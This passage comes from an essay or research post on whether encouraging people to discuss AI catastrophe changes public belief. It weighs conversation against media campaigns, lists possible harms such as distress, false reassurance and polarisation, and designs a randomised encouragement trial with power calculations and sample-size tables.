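Campaigners seem to doubt that private conversations are the most effective way to help. MIRI advises supporters to prefer communication that reaches many people, and says a podcast with hundreds of listeners may be a better use of time than a one-on-one conversation. ControlAI's *How to Help* tells individual citizens in Britain that the main thing they can do is write to their member of parliament. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a single paid YouTube collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and that a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the popular science show *SciShow* drew 1.8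 million. If one conversation did as much as 100 views, matching the collaboration would take 16,000 conversations. A conversation could do far more than 100 views, since many viewers will have forgotten the video by the next day, but the ratio would have to be enormous for one person's conversations to have as much effect.

Talk and broadcasting can also work together. Someone who sees the video may mention it at work. In the climate surveys, people who heard more about global warming in the media also discussed it more.

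### Ways that talk could do harm

The link between climate talk and later climate anxiety gives some reason to expect that talking about AI catastrophe will cause distress, although lasting differences between people could explain the link. AI catastrophe may be harder to live with than climate change, because some who warn of it expect it within a few years and an individual can do very little to prevent it. The 17% who already consider the danger almost certain would learn little from another frightening conversation.

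Conversation could also reassure people too much. A worried woman who brings up AI at dinner may hear from her brother-in-law, who works in software, that it is all hype. If he sounds confident, she may stop worrying without having learned anything about the risk. This is more likely with AI than with climate change, because a sceptic can quote prominent AI researchers who agree with him. MIRI warns supporters not to assume that other people are already dealing with the problem, and a friend can easily give that impression.

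Sometimes talk may do no more than let people feel they have responded. SmarterArticles describes someone who hears Hubinger's warning, mentions it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. This is an essayist's illustration, not data, but it fits the national climate record, in which worry rose for years without a matching rise in talk.

Polarisation would be harder to undo. MIRI says it would likely be a "very bad thing" for the issue, since any international agreement would need support from both American parties. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and opposes slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. If Democrats start describing AI catastrophe as a failure of his presidency, Republicans may come to doubt the danger for the same reason that many doubt climate change. Private conversation did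 not prevent the fall in public understanding of climate change after 2008.

These harms are as speculative as the benefits. Researchers could measure distress, false reassurance and polarisation in the same trial as the effect on belief.

### How large a trial would have to be

In an encouragement trial, researchers would randomly choose half of the participants and urge them to discuss AI catastrophe with people they know. To find a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, they would need this many people in each group:

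$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

If everyone in the encouraged group talked one standard deviation more, and talking about AI had the 0.080 effect estimated for talking about climate, the trial would need 15.7 / 0.08², or about 2,450 people per group. But many people will ignore the encouragement, and others will have one conversation and stop. If the encouragement raises talk by only 0.3 standard deviations on average, the expected effect is 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024, and the trial needs about 27,000 people per group. With 2,450 per group, it would have only a 13% chance of finding the effect.

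The table shows how much the required sample depends on the strength of the encouragement. In the last column, the researchers also adjust for each person's answer before the trial, assuming that it correlates at 0.6 with the later answer. This reduces the variance, and therefore the required sample, by 36%.

| Rise in talk from encouragement (standard deviations) | Expected effect on the outcome | People per group | People per group after adjustment |
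|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 245,000 | 157,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.024 | 27,000 | 17,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.048 | 6,800 | 4,400 |
| 1.0 | 0.080 | 2,450 | 1,570 |

Doubling the effect of the encouragement on how much people talk would cut the required sample to a quarter, so it would be worth spending money on reminders, suggested conversation openers or a little training before recruiting more people. A pilot study could cheaply measure how much each of these increases talking.

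A trial with 27,000 people in each group would be large but possible. The climate experiment in 63 countries was slightly larger, although its participants answered only once. If each survey cost $10 and each person took four, the AI trial would cost a little over $2 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously.

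Even that trial would give a fairly imprecise answer. Researchers would divide the difference between the groups by the difference in how much they talked, which turns 0.024 back into 0.08. This division also enlarges the margin of error, so the 95% interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.14, slightly wider than the interval Goldberg and colleagues obtained from their much smaller panel. The trial would need far more people for about the same precision because random encouragement changes only a small part of how much people talk. But ideology and interest in the subject could not explain the result.

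The effect for AI may be quite different from 0.08, because opinions about AI are newer than opinions about the climate and could be easier to change. If talking about AI had an effect of 0.3, the same encouragement would produce a difference of 0.09, and a trial would need about 1,900 people per group to detect it. A trial of that size would be a sensible start, because it could rule out effects large enough to make conversation an obvious priority.

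### What the trial should compare and measure

Urging people to warn their families about AI also warns the people being urged, so the trial should separate the effect of the warning from the effect of talking. It should have four groups. Two would read the same short account of what researchers think, and one of those two would then be encouraged to discuss it. The other two would not read the account, and one of them would be encouraged to talk about AI. Comparing the groups would show the effect of the information, the effect of conversation, and whether conversation has more effect when people have something accurate to pass on. The North Carolina school trial could not separate these effects.

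Researchers should choose the outcomes they measure as carefully as they choose the groups. They should ask each person to estimate the risk and to guess the median estimate among AI researchers, which would show whether talking makes people better informed or merely more alarmed. They should also measure worry, distress, party differences, and whether people contact a lawmaker. Campaigners who care mostly about public pressure may find contact with lawmakers the most useful measure.

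A single follow-up could show that talk changed people's views but not whether the change lasted. With three or more waves, researchers could see how much of the extra talk continued after the reminders stopped and how quickly any change in belief faded. These two quantities affect the loop gain most, and the climate studies provide little evidence about either.

Observing the whole loop in one experiment would be impractical, even with more waves. At the gain of 0.008 from the climate coefficients, a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in talk would lead to a further rise of 0.0024, which would take about 2.7 million people per group to detect. Researchers would do better to test each half separately. They could test whether talk changes beliefs by encouraging people to talk, and whether better-informed people start more conversations by giving people the written account.

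The group that receives neither, followed over three waves, would also serve as an ordinary panel study of AI talk. Researchers could fit the cross-lagged model to its answers, as Goldberg and colleagues did for climate change, and compare the estimate with the experimental result. If the panel gave 0.08 and the experiment gave something near zero, that would be good evidence that lasting differences between people can produce the appearance of a feedback loop. It would also cast doubt on the climate estimate.

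Finally, researchers should survey the people participants might talk to. Before the random assignment, each participant would name two friends or relatives with whom they might discuss AI. If they were asked afterward, participants who had been encouraged to talk might name whoever had been easiest to talk to. The researchers would then survey the friends and relatives of participants in every group, without telling them which group the participant was in.

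Two conversation partners of the same participant tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than two strangers. If their answers correlate at 0.3, the pair provides about as much information as 1.5 independent people (2 / 1.3). Partners are also likely to change less than participants, since some will never have the conversation. But their answers would show whether talking makes the relaxed friend more worried or the worried person more relaxed. In the second case, a campaign could get millions of people talking about AI catastrophe and leave the country less concerned.
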